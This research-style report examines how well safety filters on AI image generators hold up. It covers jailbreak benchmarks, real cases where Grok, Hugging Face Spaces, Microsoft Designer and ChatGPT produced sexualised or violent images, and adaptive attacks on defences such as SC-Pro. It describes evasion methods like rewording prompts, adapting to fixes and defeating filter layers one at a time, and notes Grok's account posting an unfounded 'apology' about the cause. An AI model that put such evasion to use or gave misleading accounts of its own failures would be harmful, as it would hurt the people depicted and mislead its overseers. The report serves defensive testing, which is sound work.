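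The researchers also didn't measure the strict threshold's false-positive rate. A filter that blocks anything with a score above 0.05 would probably block many pictures of swimsuits, paintings and medical subjects. Few commercial services could use such a setting without knowing that rate.

*Mirage* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports high success rates for attacks aimed directly at the output filter. The attacks used a limited number of queries against three filters whose internals the attacker couldn't see.

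### Images that pass but aren't prohibited

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) separately counted the prompts that passed the filters and those that produced a harmful image. It applied five existing attacks to 400 prompts for prohibited images in eight categories, then sent the resulting prompts to seven open-weight generators. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, and MultiHeaded, one of the classifiers from *UnsafeBench*, checked the images. GPT-4o judged the outputs, and people verified its verdicts.

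Two of the attacks looked very successful if judged only by what passed:

| Attack | Prompts that passed both filters | Prompts that produced a harmful image, checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 54–59% | 4–8% |
| PGJ | 50–52% | 1–6% |

For two of the five attacks, between 86% and 98% of the prompts that passed the filters led to nothing harmful, depending on which of the seven generators was tested. These attacks mostly made requests look innocent, and the generators responded with innocent pictures. The other three attacks passed the filters no more than 8.25% of the time, but for two of them, nearly every prompt that passed produced a harmful image. The highest human-checked success rate for any attack on any generator was 8.25%.

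Attack success rates judged by GPT-4o were never more than half a percentage point above those judged by people, so GPT-4o wrongly flagged few images here. Its rates were also never below the human ones, as one would expect if people reviewed only the images GPT-4o had flagged. In that case, the comparison would show its false positives but not the harmful images it missed.

Jin and colleagues' formal definition of success also requires the image to match the original request, but their reported success rates don't include this condition. For the two attacks in the table, only 30% to 48% of the generated images matched the request, so an attacker with a specific goal would probably have succeeded less often than the reported rates suggest.

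The low rates don't mean that the output filter was strong. In a separate test on about 11,400 generated images, Jin and colleagues measured how well several filters separate prohibited pictures from harmless ones:

| Filter | Prohibited images caught | Harmless images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |
| MultiHeaded | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
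| Microsoft's Azure image moderation | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |

MultiHeaded missed nearly half of the prohibited images without any attack. The prompt filter, together with the attacks' tendency to lose the prohibited content, must therefore account for much of the protection. (OpenAI's free classifier did so badly partly because the test included subjects such as hate and disinformation, which it doesn't score in images.)

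These figures also suggest that the attacks may have achieved very little. GPT-4o-mini missed about 17% of prohibited prompts in the eight categories. If every missed prompt produced a prohibited image and MultiHeaded missed 46.5% of those images, sending the original prompts unchanged would succeed about 8% of the time. Generators don't always draw what the prompt asks for, so this is an upper estimate if the two filters make independent errors. But it is about as high as the best result of any attack, and the main comparison didn't include unchanged prompts as a baseline, so we can't tell whether the attacks did any better.

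The choice of prompts can also distort a success rate. Jin and colleagues relabelled the 4,703 prompts in I2P, which many studies use as a source of harmful requests, and judged 36% of them safe or irrelevant. A study that counted every I2P prompt as an attempt to get something prohibited would understate the success rate if its judge was good, but could overstate it if the judge flagged harmless images.

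Such differences make it risky to compare rates from separate studies, even for the same attack. Kharlapenko and colleagues got nothing prohibited from DALL·E 3 with PGJ. XSafeAI used PGJ and one other attack on two commercial generators and reports worst-case safe rates of 54% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.67% for Seedream 4.5, meaning that up to 46% and about 80% of the results were unsafe. The two studies covered different subjects and used different judges, so the published rates alone are not enough to tell whether Nano Banana Pro is easier to attack than DALL·E 3.

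## What happened when public image services produced prohibited images?

In the best-known public cases, people rarely had to defeat a strong filter. Most of the leading image-editing tools that researchers audited on Hugging Face had no filter, and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised pictures of real people when users simply asked. Filter evasion seems to have played a part in the explicit images of Taylor Swift in 2024 and in a 2026 finding about ChatGPT.

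A prohibited image can reach a user because the service has no filter, the user has removed the filter, the operator's policy allows the image, the filter makes an ordinary mistake, or someone deliberately evades the filter. These causes need different remedies. For example, improving a classifier doesn't help if the service doesn't run one.

| Case | Most likely failure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
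| Image-editing tools on Hugging Face, 2026 | No filter | Whether developers left the filter out or removed it |
| Grok's image editor, from December 2025 | Rules that allowed sexualised edits of adults, and misses on images of children | Whether an output filter checked the pictures |
| Images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | Evasion of a hosted service | Which tool made the images |
| ChatGPT images, June 2026 | Evasion with a simple prompt | Which of ChatGPT's safeguards failed |

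None of the four cases clearly involved a user removing a filter. Such removals probably seldom become public, because no operator is there to notice when someone switches off the safety checker on their own computer.

### Tools without a filter

Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million Spaces, web pages where anyone can run an AI model without installing it. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied Spaces in the summer of 2026 because some people were using them to make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three tests.

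For the first, they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed signs of an output filter, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Most of the filters were the Stable Diffusion safety checker, which was four years old by then. The language model may have misread some of the code, and this method would miss a filter that ran elsewhere, such as on a remote service that the Space called.

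The second test checked whether the missing filters mattered. The researchers gave the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces the same AI-generated picture of a woman, with a short, undisguised request to undress her. Seven produced the image. Google's Gemini and ChatGPT would normally refuse such a request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). One request per model is enough to show that a model can make such an image, but not how reliably it does so.

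For the third test, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. Every user got an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person, so a filter that protected only celebrities would have helped very few of the people targeted.

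Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound, because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual content. But it could also be too high, because someone who wanted a nude may have kept rewording the request after each error message, while someone who wanted to remove a background may have gone elsewhere.

Even so, the result undermines the usual argument for a lenient threshold. The filter in the earlier example missed 5% of prohibited images and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest. Most of the images it blocked were harmless because only 1% of all images were prohibited. On these Spaces, about 61% of requests were attempts to sexualise someone. If every request produced the requested picture, nearly 99% of the images blocked by the same filter would be prohibited.

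Hugging Face's content policy already prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. In a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cites WIRED as reporting that the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and said it was working on the problem. The company also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. Hassan asked whether it had tried, and what had prevented it.

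A week later, AI Forensics updated its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe an alternative, a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can make nonconsensual intimate images. The researchers ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. This suggests that Hugging Face could find many of the unfiltered tools without scanning every picture they make. It doesn't disprove the company's claim, because testing an app from time to time is a much smaller job than scanning all its output.

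Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found a Hugging Face user who hosted more than a dozen add-ons for producing nude deepfakes of well-known people in and around politics. The add-ons work with a model that people mainly use to generate pornography. Hugging Face had removed some similar files after earlier investigations, but Transformer found many others still available. Anyone who downloads one can run it privately, where no output filter on Hugging Face's website can check the results, so the platform's main option is to remove the files.

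### Grok's image editor

In late December 2025, Grok gained an "edit image" button that let users alter pictures on X (TRT World, *Grok under fire after safeguards fail to block sexualised images of minors*, 2026). A plain text command was enough to change someone's clothes to a bikini or lingerie, according to The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children*. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes some results in which children were undressed, posed sexually or shown being physically harmed.

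The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its AI incident register, reports that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between December 29 and January 9, or roughly 250,000 a day. About 23,000 of them, or about 1,900 a day, probably showed minors. These counts aren't enough to calculate the false-negative rate of Grok's safeguards, which also depends on how many prohibited images they blocked.

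The admission of "lapses in safeguards" quoted in many news reports came from the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) quotes posts in which Grok described "isolated cases" and promised improvements. The Decoder attributes the admission to xAI, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) notes that Grok generated a longer "apology" at a user's request, while xAI itself had been silent for days. Mishra and Sriram reported that xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters asked for comment.

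A chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without information about which safeguards its developer uses or why they failed, so the posts are weak evidence about the cause. The phrase "isolated cases" is also hard to reconcile with thousands of images a day.

xAI's later restrictions are more informative. On January 14, the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The limit applied to all users, including paying subscribers, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI puts limits on Grok image editing after concerns from California, Europe* (2026). xAI also planned to block some image generation by location, in places where the images were illegal, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

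If xAI had to add a rule against bikini edits, its system had presumably been allowing them. This part of the case looks like a gap in the rules that even a perfect nudity filter wouldn't have closed. A checker that sees only the finished image can't distinguish a holiday photograph from an edit that humiliates a stranger. A service that also checks the upload and the request may still be unable to determine whether the person pictured agreed.

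The images of children are different, because the posts from Grok's account described child sexual abuse material as prohibited. If xAI did intend to block it, the safeguards failed on a large scale. These could have been prompt checks, refusal training, an output filter or some combination. The statements from xAI and Grok don't identify which, so it is unclear whether a classifier passed the images or never examined them.

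Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images of people after the January restrictions, even when users stated that the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. This failure is hard to blame on a classifier's inability to see consent in a picture, because users had stated the lack of consent in words.

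Regulators have been slower than the company to act. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January. By October, it had gathered its evidence but hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. The investigation covers how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users can report it and how X's moderators respond. It doesn't cover the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, because the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots.

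Ofcom negotiated changes to that app. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, blocked images of real people in revealing clothing, and later stopped people with UK internet addresses from generating or viewing pornography with the app. The second change implies that SpaceXAI had previously allowed pornography there in at least some circumstances. It also means that a picture that counts as a filter failure in the UK could be permitted output in another country.

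### The Taylor Swift images

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. They received more than 45 million views before they were removed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer*. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to the message board 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Designer, a Microsoft image generator, to make sexual images of celebrities.

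The evidence that Designer made the Swift images is inconclusive, though some later accounts state it as fact. Microsoft investigated but couldn't confirm it, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*, and SiliconANGLE (2024) wrote only that Designer "appears" to have been used. People who swap images on a Telegram channel can use more than one tool. If the images came from a private copy of Stable Diffusion with the safety checker switched off, the case would be an example of a removed filter and wouldn't involve Designer's safeguards.

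404 Media had stronger evidence that people were using Designer to make images of other celebrities, and Microsoft responded to it. The service ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3, and VentureBeat noted that Microsoft's terms already prohibited nudity and pornography, so the problem wasn't a gap in policy. The reports of a "loophole" suggest that users had found wording that got past the prompt filter. An output filter that blocked nudity should still have caught the images, whatever the prompt said. Microsoft publicly referred only to strengthening its "existing safety systems", so it is unclear whether an output filter missed these images or didn't check them.

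SiliconANGLE reported that the new protections included stricter prompt filtering. They seem to have had some effect, since a user quoted in B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* complained that requests for several celebrities now produced generic women who only looked similar. Replacing the celebrity with a generic woman reduces the harm to the named person even when the output filter misses the nudity. It does less for someone who isn't famous, whose name the model wouldn't recognise, and doesn't protect victims on a service that accepts uploaded photographs of them.

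X also temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name. It restored them the following Monday, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and promised to keep removing the images.

### Mindgard's prompt for ChatGPT

The clearest case of deliberate evasion came from Mindgard, a British AI security company. Its researchers slightly changed a prompt that people were sharing as a joke, and the latest public version of ChatGPT responded with sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence. The BBC reported the findings in June 2026, and the story also appeared on Capital FM as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

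The attackers had only an ordinary user's access and a simple prompt. They started from a popular joke, and other users could easily have made a similar change to it by accident. This makes evasion hard to distinguish from an ordinary miss in this case.

According to the security company Malwarebytes, Mindgard had reported the problem to OpenAI in May and apparently hadn't received a response when it published its own account. OpenAI did tell the BBC that it had introduced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt" and that it had several layers of protection.

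After OpenAI's fix, the researchers found that small changes to the prompt still worked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). The BBC's story, republished by Graphic Online as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, includes a redacted image that Mindgard made after OpenAI said it had addressed the prompt. This was a small-scale adaptive attack, because Mindgard adjusted its prompt after OpenAI changed its defence. A test that repeated only the original prompt would have missed the remaining weakness.

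In July, Mindgard told Axios that the method also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content, yet Grok produced nude women and bloody body parts. A prompt filter would have had little to detect, so the output filter was the main protection. These pictures differed from the bikini edits because nudity and gore are visible in the image itself. If an output filter checked them under a policy that prohibited such content, it wrongly let them through.

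A few examples can't show how often that happens. OpenAI's filters missed about one in 25 violations in its own test of Images 2.0, so anyone who made enough violating images would expect some to get through. A prompt that worked nearly every time would be a much more serious finding. Readers could tell these cases apart if Mindgard or OpenAI published the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, as Kharlapenko and colleagues did for their attack on OpenAI's models.

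### A legal duty to have safeguards

The Hugging Face and Grok cases have prompted regulators to ask whether a company may offer an image tool without adequate safeguards. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred the AI Forensics findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal online content.

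Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers selling systems for this purpose and using them for it. It also covers putting systems on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

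It isn't yet clear who has to provide the safeguards when one company publishes a model, someone else builds a Space around it and Hugging Face hosts the Space. Hassan's letter asked Hugging Face to explain each party's role. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission also used an existing law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop such apps from spreading on their services. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced that act instead. The Commission is still investigating Grok under the act.

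The meaning of "reasonable" will matter most to people who build filters. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. A developer who adds the Stable Diffusion safety checker to an image editor would have a safety measure, and it might well block many of the nudes that AI Forensics obtained. But the checker would do little about the bikini edits that spread on X, because it doesn't receive the original photograph or the request.

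## Which defences have been tested against attackers who adapt?

Developers have tested several newer defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked, and the attacks usually succeeded more often. SC-Pro, which checks each request several times with small random changes, let through 18% of attack prompts before the attackers adapted and 60% afterwards. Some defences inside the generator weakened much less. There seem to be no adaptive tests of detection during generation or of account monitoring on image generators.

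In nearly all of these tests, developers attacked their own defences. The same was true of most tests on the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke, so a good result shows only that one team's attacks failed.

### Checking a request more than once

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *SC-Pro* that prompts tuned to get past a filter often failed after small changes to the prompt's embedding or the starting noise, while most harmless requests still passed. Their defence generates a picture from the original request and from each of 15 versions with small random changes, then runs an existing output filter on all 16 pictures. The request passes only if the share of pictures that pass the filter is above a threshold.

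Suppose at least 13 of the 16 pictures must pass. If each version of an attack prompt has an independent 60% chance of passing, the attack succeeds less than 7% of the time. A harmless request whose versions each have a 99% chance almost always passes. But if an attacker finds a prompt whose versions each have a 90% chance, the attack succeeds 93% of the time, slightly more often than against a single check.

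Park and colleagues tested SC-Pro on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 200 prompts of each kind. The automated attack had full access to the generator and the safety checker, and the researchers reused its prompts against the other two filters.

| Filter | Ordinary requests blocked, without → with SC-Pro | Automated attack prompts passed | Sexual prompts written by people that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 1.3% → 11.3% | 67.3% → 18.7% | 48.7% → 12.3% |
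| MultiHeaded | 1.2% → 2.5% | 63.0% → 38.7% | 50.8% → 24.5% |
| Q16 | 8.5% → 14.0% | 72.7% → 53.2% | 83.8% → 74.5% |

SC-Pro stopped the most attacks when it used the safety checker, but it then blocked about one in nine ordinary requests. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, SC-Pro only reduced the automated attack's pass rate from 69.0% to 45.5%. The pass rates include any pictures that passed because they were harmless.

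Generating 16 pictures also makes the defence slow, at 65 seconds on an older data-centre processor. A lighter version, which makes its test pictures with a one-step generator, took 2.5 seconds. But combined with the safety checker, it let through 54.8% of the prompts written by people, more than the checker did alone. Another option that takes less computation is to add noise to one finished picture and check the noisy copies. This cut the automated attack's pass rate to 37.0%, achieving more than half of the full method's improvement.

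The researchers then adapted the attack to SC-Pro by searching for prompts that would survive its random changes. The pass rate rose from 18.3% to 59.8%, not far below the 67.3% the original attack achieved against the safety checker alone. SC-Pro still helped, since 93.1% of the adapted prompts got past the checker without it. Finding 200 prompts took seven days on one processor, or about 50 minutes per prompt. That might deter a casual user, but an attacker could share a finished prompt with others.

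For image editing, trying to adapt the attack made it worse. Even with SC-Pro switched off, its pass rate fell from 80.3% to 6.6%. The adapted attack's 1.6% pass rate against SC-Pro is therefore poor evidence of robustness, and the unadapted attack's 24.6% is a better guide.

### Detecting a violation during generation

A diffusion model predicts noise at every step, and the prediction depends on the image being generated. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small classifier to detect prohibited content from the predicted noise at step 5 of 50. If it detects any, the program stops generating the image. The idea is that a disguised prompt may look harmless as text but still has to lead the model towards the same kind of image as an undisguised one.

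The classifier was 91.0% accurate on undisguised prompts and 93.9% accurate on prompts from existing attacks. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, it wrongly flagged 26.1% of harmless prompts in the first test and 7.4% in the second, an average of 16.8%. If 1% of a million requests were harmful, a filter with those average rates would catch 9,500 harmful requests and block about 166,000 harmless ones.

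The accuracy figures may also be misleading. Yang and colleagues took their harmful prompts from I2P and their harmless ones from captions of ordinary photographs. Jin and colleagues judged 36% of I2P prompts safe or irrelevant. If that share also applied to this test, a detector that classified every prompt correctly would match only 82% of the test's labels. The classifier matched 91%, which suggests that it partly learned to tell I2P prompts from photo captions.

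Yang and colleagues compared their method with seven prompt filters, but not with a filter that checks finished pictures. They describe the extra computing time as negligible without giving a measurement, though stopping early would save most of the computation on blocked requests. None of the attacks targeted this defence. An attacker who knew about it could look for prompts whose predicted noise seems harmless at the one step the classifier checks, but the researchers report no test of this.

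### Steering towards a safe picture

An operator can also change what the generator draws instead of blocking it. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, add two small networks to an otherwise unchanged generator. Every few steps, the first estimates from the unfinished picture how likely the result is to be sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited. The second uses this estimate to choose a number a between 0 and 1, which determines how strongly to intervene. The program then changes the predicted noise:

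new noise = predicted noise − κ · a · d

Here κ is a fixed scale and d is an "unsafe direction". To find d, the program compares how the user's prompt and a stock unsafe prompt each change the noise, and keeps only the parts where both change it in the same direction. If a is 0, the program generates the image as usual.

Han and Lee trained the second network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good outcomes. The reward increased when the network lowered the estimated risk or produced attractive pictures that matched the prompt, and decreased when it intervened strongly.

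On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Han and Lee's defence cut the share of pictures rated inappropriate from 41% to 21% for undisguised prompts and from 49% to 17% for prompts from existing attacks. The best earlier method they tested reached 21% and 20%, so the improvement over it was small. They rated the pictures with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation classifier, both of which they had also used in training, but results were similar with Q16, which played no part in training. About a fifth of the pictures were still rated inappropriate, so a service would need an output filter as well.

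The method doesn't block pictures, so it has no false-positive rate in the usual sense, but it may alter harmless ones. Han and Lee don't report how often this happens. FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, rose from 14.4 to 15.8 (lower is better). Generation took about two seconds per picture when the method intervened every five steps, and more than four seconds when it intervened at every step. Han and Lee don't give a time for the generator without the defence.

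In the adaptive tests, the attacker could switch the prompt partway through generation and alter the unfinished picture inside the generator. When the attacker did not adapt, Q16 classified 28% of the results as inappropriate. This rose to 31% when the attacker also tried to fool the first network, and to 35% when the attack targeted the whole defence. Similar attacks on the unprotected generator produced inappropriate pictures at least 60% of the time.

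The defence therefore lost little, but the threat model is unrealistic because users of a hosted service can't alter a half-finished picture, and people who run the generator themselves can remove the defence. A more realistic attacker would search for prompts while the defence was running. Han and Lee acknowledge that other kinds of adaptive attack remain an open question.

Two other defences work on the encoded prompt. *PromptSafe* (2025) describes one that adds trained vectors to it, with a strength that depends on a small network's estimate of the prompt's toxicity. *SafeGuider* (2025) describes the other and tests it against attackers with full knowledge of the generator and the defence. The table shows how much attackers gained by adapting. Its rows count different things, so they don't rank the defences.

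| Defence | What the figures count | Attacker who didn't adapt | Attacker who adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-Pro with the safety checker | Prompts that passed | 18.3% | 59.8% |
| Han and Lee's steering method | Pictures Q16 judged inappropriate | 28% | 35% |
| PromptSafe | Unsafe pictures | 6.25% | 9.13% |
| SafeGuider | Successful attacks | 0.46% | 1.84% at most |

The attack success rate against SafeGuider quadrupled but stayed low, while the same prompts succeeded 87% of the time without the defence. *AEGIS* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a defence that changes selected internal signals during image generation. Attackers who knew the mechanism could partly avoid triggering it, but their pictures came out safe. Such results may mean that attackers can't evade the defence without losing the prohibited content, or that the developers didn't find the best attack.

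### Adversarial training

To make the robust version of CLIP described earlier, the researchers started with an ordinary CLIP image encoder φ₀ and trained a new version φ to make this quantity small:

max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of |φ₀(x) − φ(x′)|²

For each training image, the program searches for the small alteration that moves the embedding furthest from the original. It then adjusts the new encoder so that the altered image's embedding stays close to the original one. The training needs no NSFW labels. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, they still work with CLIP's text embeddings. An operator could therefore try the new encoder in a filter like the safety checker, but would need to retest the filter's thresholds.

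In the NSFW test described earlier, the robust version of CLIP caught far more altered images than ordinary CLIP, but false positives on unaltered images rose from 4.6% to 7.8%. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports a separate test on photographs of guns, in which the robust version caught 92.4% of altered images and ordinary CLIP caught 9.9%. The robust encoder has the same design as the ordinary one, so it takes no longer to run, but its accuracy on ImageNet is 62.6% rather than 71.8%, which could matter for a filter that has to recognise many kinds of object.

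The NSFW test was only partly adaptive, because the attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled images. The only reported attack with full knowledge was against LAION's detector. The training also covers only small pixel changes, so it may do little against prompts that produce paintings or crowded scenes.

Other developers include images altered by a known attack in their training data, as with the NSFW detector described in *Towards Safe Synthetic Image Generation On the Web* (2025). Such a detector may recognise more images of that kind but still fail against a new attack. PerspectiveVision's high robust accuracy has a similar limit, because its developers used only standard attacks.

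### Do several filters multiply protection?

If two filters each miss 10% of prohibited images and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they miss exactly the same images, together they still miss 10%, and the second filter adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

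P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation ρ measures how much the filters' mistakes overlap. If both filters have a miss rate of 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation | Prohibited images that both filters miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

In OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0, a real service, the prompt layer missed 156 of 685 violations, the image layer missed 87, and 27 got past both. If the layers' errors had been independent, about 20 would have got past both, so the errors were only weakly correlated (about 0.08). In thinking mode, 12.5% of violations got past both layers, compared with about 12.1% expected under independence. A prompt filter and an image filter therefore seem to complement each other well, at least on prompts fixed in advance.

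Two filters of the same kind may have many more misses in common. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for text checks on AI agents' actions, without an adaptive attacker. Two language models each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those models, close to the expected 1.4%. Adding more rules reduced the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that groups of three models had missed. An operator choosing a second filter should therefore measure how much it catches of what the first one misses, since its accuracy alone doesn't show this.

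Some of the overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for any filter, but Yang couldn't separate this from weaknesses that the models share. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) reports that image filters can also fail together, with six commercial moderation services and nine vision-language models all missing the same altered images.

An attacker who adapts can search for images that every layer misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave attackers knowledge of seven safeguards around a language model. One classifier reduced their main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. A second attack with a thirtieth of the budget succeeded against that classifier 19% of the time. Estimates from tests of single layers also overstated the whole stack's performance wherever the data were good enough to compare them. The stack refused 83% of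 harmless requests, compared with an estimated 60%.

LAION's detector and the robust version of CLIP together caught 91.0% of altered unsafe images. The researchers attacked each detector separately and counted a miss only if both attacks worked. This is cautious because a real attacker would have to fool both detectors with the same image. But an attacker with full knowledge can always fool LAION's detector, so against that attacker the evidence supports a detection rate of at most 82.8%, which the robust version of CLIP achieved alone.

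Even correlated filters can be worth combining. *DiSCO* (2026) describes a method that adds words to a prompt to steer the generator away from prohibited content. Adding it to existing defences reduced attack success by a further 52.5%, as measured by NudeNet. Layering defences, like using a stricter threshold, also blocks more harmless pictures. Two filters that each wrongly block 2% of harmless pictures will together block almost 4% if their errors are independent, but only 2% if they block the same ones. Operators therefore benefit most from combining filters that miss different prohibited pictures but wrongly block the same harmless ones.

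Attackers may also be able to defeat the layers one at a time. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that others have done this to a language-model pipeline. It is easier if the service reveals which layer blocked a request, as OpenAI's error message did when it gave the stage as "output".

### Detecting repeated attempts

Attackers usually need many attempts to find a weakness, and an operator can look for those attempts even if it can't recognise the one that will succeed. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a defence for image classifiers that stores recent queries and flags a new one that is too similar to them, because attackers who can't see the weights often make many small changes to the same image.

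The defence depends on its similarity threshold. A looser threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how well any such system can catch attacks without flagging honest users. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that adapted attacks could still defeat these defences.

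All of this work concerns classifiers that receive images from users. An image generator receives prompts, and honest users also send many similar prompts while they refine a picture, so similarity alone is probably a weaker warning sign there. Counting blocked requests might work better. No public test seems to have measured how well either approach works on an image generator against attackers who know about it.

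Suspending accounts after repeated blocks could lower an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a filter misses 5% of an attacker's attempts, independently, and the operator suspends an account after its third blocked request. The attacker gets a prohibited picture unless the first three attempts are all blocked, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%, compared with 64% for 20 attempts without suspension. But an attacker with ten accounts can have 30 requests blocked before losing them all, which raises the chance to 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

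The rule would also punish honest users. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless pictures, someone who makes 150 of them can expect three blocks and a suspended account. An operator could count only recent blocks or blocks for serious violations, but an attacker who knew the rule could work more slowly or spread the attempts across more accounts.

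## How should a filter be tested against adaptive attacks?

A developer should give people who know how the filter works a fixed budget to get prohibited images past it, then have other people check whether the images that passed are really prohibited. The developer has to settle the policy, the assumed attacker and the threshold before the attack begins, and repeat the test whenever the system changes. Most countries forbid testers to create or possess child sexual abuse material, so tests for it have to rely on substitutes.

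### Before the attack

The test starts with a written policy on what counts as prohibited, including rulings on hard cases such as paintings and medical pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues drafted strict criteria for each category, ran small pilot tests, tightened the wording where harmless pictures had counted as violations, and froze the criteria before the comparisons they reported. Without a frozen policy, people can decide what counts after seeing the results. If 1,000 attempts produce 20 clear violations and 30 borderline ones, the success rate could be 2% or 5%, depending on whether the borderline ones count.

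The developer also writes down the threat model. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic, and a tester can take credit for an attack that no customer could carry out.

Next, the developer freezes the filter's version, its threshold and the other safeguards that will be running. Outside testers can't stop the operator of a hosted service from updating it during the test, but they can send the same control requests at the start and end, and treat the results with suspicion if the service blocks a very different share the second time.

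The filter's threshold has to stay the same for every measurement. A developer who tested attacks at a strict threshold and measured false positives at a lenient one could report two good numbers that the filter can't achieve at the same time.

The testers then measure the ordinary false-negative and false-positive rates on labelled pictures. When Jin and colleagues compared prompt filters, GPT-4o caught 91% of harmful prompts, more than any other filter, but it also blocked 55% of harmless ones. If they had tested only harmful prompts, it would have looked like the best choice.

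As a baseline, testers also need to measure how often undisguised requests produce a prohibited image, generating the same number of images per prompt as in the attack. If that rate is 4%, an attack that succeeds 4% of the time works no better than asking directly.

### During and after the attack

Testers should know everything about the filter that the threat model allows and be free to change their approach after each result. A collection of old attack prompts is a poor substitute. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried about 2,000 prompts published with an earlier attack. According to their automated judge, fewer than 1% worked on DALL·E 3 and none worked on GPT-Image-2. Their own adaptive attack still got explicit nudity from GPT-Image-2, so testing with only the old prompts could have led someone to wrongly declare it secure.

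The testers should agree in advance on a budget for image requests, working hours and accounts. If they can stop whenever they like, the result will depend partly on how patient they are. Several people or teams should work separately, because one may find a weakness that the others miss.

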